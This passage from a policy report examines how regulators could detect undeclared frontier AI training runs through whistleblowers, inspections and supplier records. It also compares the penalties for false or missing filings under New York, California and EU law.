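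To find hidden runs, the registrar depends on people who know about them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 people credited with work on GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Others, such as data centre workers and suppliers, may also know enough to report a violation. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a hidden run, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With a team of 30, it would be 26%. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might use a small, carefully vetted group, and that teams may shrink anyway as AI takes over engineering work.

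An employee may know how much compute a training run used but not what the company told the government. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet officials regularly, which would make it harder for the company to silence them. Nobody knows how many of the employees' tips would be mistaken. Some would come from people who had misunderstood the rules or held a grudge, but officials could check a tip against chip and electricity records before approaching the company.

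California's law protects whistleblowers, but with gaps. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), developers must inform employees of their rights if those employees deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only keeps a cluster running might not receive that notice. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections, an analysis by the California Legislature shows, although a contractor who installs servers could be well placed to notice an undeclared cluster.

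Congress is considering paying informants who report export violations. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, they would receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected as a result, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* explains that the bill copies a Securities and Exchange Commission programme that has helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a House version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), but the full House had not voted on it by June.

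Lawfare gives an example of an export violation that came to light without such tips. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, reported the violation to the US authorities only after a private research firm, TechInsights, found that a Huawei AI chip appeared to have come from TSMC's factories. By then, millions of chips had gone to China.

The bill would not reward anyone for reporting a missing registration. A registry could offer such rewards, but the fine would limit their size. Thirty per cent of a year's penalty for not filing in New York would be about $110,000, which is not much for an engineer who might never work in the industry again. The same share of the EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover would be $90 million.

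Inspectors can follow up tips in person. MIRI's draft treaty would allow the United States and China to inspect sites at random or on suspicion. Random visits would mostly be wasted, since on Parshall's figures for a run split among 131 small American sites, inspectors would visit about 1,800 uninvolved premises for every site they found. Baker and colleagues treat inspections only as a supplement, because sites must first be identified by other means, and a well-hidden one may escape notice. But if Larkfield's 23,000 chips are in one building and an employee has identified it, a single visit may be enough.

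Many of these checks will raise suspicion without proving a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that officials first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or staff in question more closely, and if necessary examine code or other confidential material. In extreme cases, they could demand that the company switch off its clusters during the investigation. Partial penalties would discourage a company from committing several ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. A registrar that only keeps records could ask for clarification, and could investigate if it had access to the right records, but it could not shut a cluster down.

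### Six layers for checking a hostile state

Baker and colleagues studied how one state could check another's AI development if chip makers, cloud companies and developers might all be helping their government to cheat. This is a harder problem than a national registry faces. They interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough if fully implemented.

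| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips record what they run for confidential analysis | Insecure chips may need replacing, and a rival state may control their supply |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors outside the chip | Power readings show the total work, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the declared jobs | Imprecise, and small margins of error may require a sensor for every chip |
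| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations, with protection and perhaps rewards | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers expose false declarations | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Governments could set up the three layers that rely on people without waiting for new technology. The other layers need much more development, and Kimpson's experiment is an early test of one component. The blogger David (in Somerville) judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on, for example, inspectors and satellites.

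A national registry can usually trust at least one of a developer's suppliers. A utility, or a cloud company that hasn't invested in Larkfield, has little reason to help Larkfield lie, so its records can provide much of the evidence that hostile states would have to get from sensors. The costlier layers of verification matter when a developer owns its data centre and generates its own power, or when its government is helping it to hide.

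### What a false or missing filing costs

In New York, a large developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, which DIGIT, the state's AI office, can impose after a hearing. The text published by the New York State Senate sets the same penalty for failing to correct false information. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, about 0.4% of the compute cost of a $100 million run and less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4.

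The developer would also have to pay any share it owed of the office's running costs, which could be the larger sum. If the office cost $5 million a year and eight companies split that equally, each would owe $625,000.

New York's attorney general can separately sue large developers for specified violations, including failing to submit required reports and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. According to EconoTimes, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It is less clear whether a missing registration counts as a missing report, although under the registration section, its penalties are additional to any others in the act.

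California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to a large developer that doesn't publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains that only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and that developers have a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith. The legislature had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million.

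SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The bill covered newly trained models that cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly, so the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

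The EU's maximum fine is far higher. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can do so for breaking the act's rules, including the duty to notify, and for giving false or incomplete answers to a request for documents. This table shows each maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover and a $100 million training run.

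| Law | Maximum penalty | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| New York, not filing | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid costs | $365,000 a year, plus costs |
| New York, attorney general's cases | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Same |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Same |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $300 million |

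A company deciding whether to file would compare these penalties with what it would save by not filing, rather than with the cost of a training run, which shows how easily it could pay. In New York, not filing would save it little more than a short form and its share of the office's costs, because the law's safety duties apply whether or not it registers. A small penalty may be enough to persuade it to file.

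In Europe, where notification brings much heavier duties, a developer has more to gain by not filing. If Larkfield had $1 billion in turnover and saw a 10% chance of being caught, the maximum fine of $30 million would give it an expected fine of $3 million. If complying would cost more than that and money were its only concern, Larkfield would not file. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would increase the expected fine as much as making the fine five times larger.

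### Why large companies would file anyway

Large developers risk more than the fine. Customers and rivals can spot a gap in New York's public list, and so many employees know about a frontier run that the company can't count on all of them to stay quiet. The European Commission can also restrict sales of a model in Europe, which would cost a company with many European customers far more than a day's penalty in New York.

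Liability to investors could add to the pressure to report accurately. Dean and Larsen would first place compute disclosures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, then move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully to avoid making false statements. They admit that executives may still deceive auditors, or that staff may mislead their own leaders.

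Penalties deter some developers much less. A foreign company with no assets or customers in the country can ignore a fine, and a shell company can close before anyone collects it. A volunteer network may have nobody to fine. Another country's penalties will hardly deter a government training its own model, and a company that expects a secret model to earn billions might decide that even the EU's maximum fine is worth paying. For these developers, a registrar has to rely on the suppliers of chips, cloud services and electricity, which have something to lose from penalties.

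### Staff and access

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes California's approach in its title. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can check the claims. One of the writers is Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal and now works at Anthropic. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

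The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is harsher in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is right about training compute, because California doesn't collect a figure that anyone could check. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors.

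The state has real powers once it has something to investigate. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in the month before, and says it is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. But the break-in was public knowledge, and an undeclared training run would give the attorney general no such starting point.

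In New York, DIGIT and the attorney general's enforcement unit have only just begun to hire. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, will lead the enforcement unit. Registered developers pay DIGIT's costs, so funding may be less of a problem than recruiting engineers who could otherwise work for those developers.

The European Commission can evaluate a model directly as well as demand documents, but those powers don't clearly extend to entering a data centre.

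Checking filings shouldn't take many people. If each one took an engineer two weeks, 30 filings a year would need little more than one full-time post. Searching for undeclared runs could occupy any number of staff, so a small office should first get access to records of cloud bills, large electricity connections and chip sales to learn where to look.
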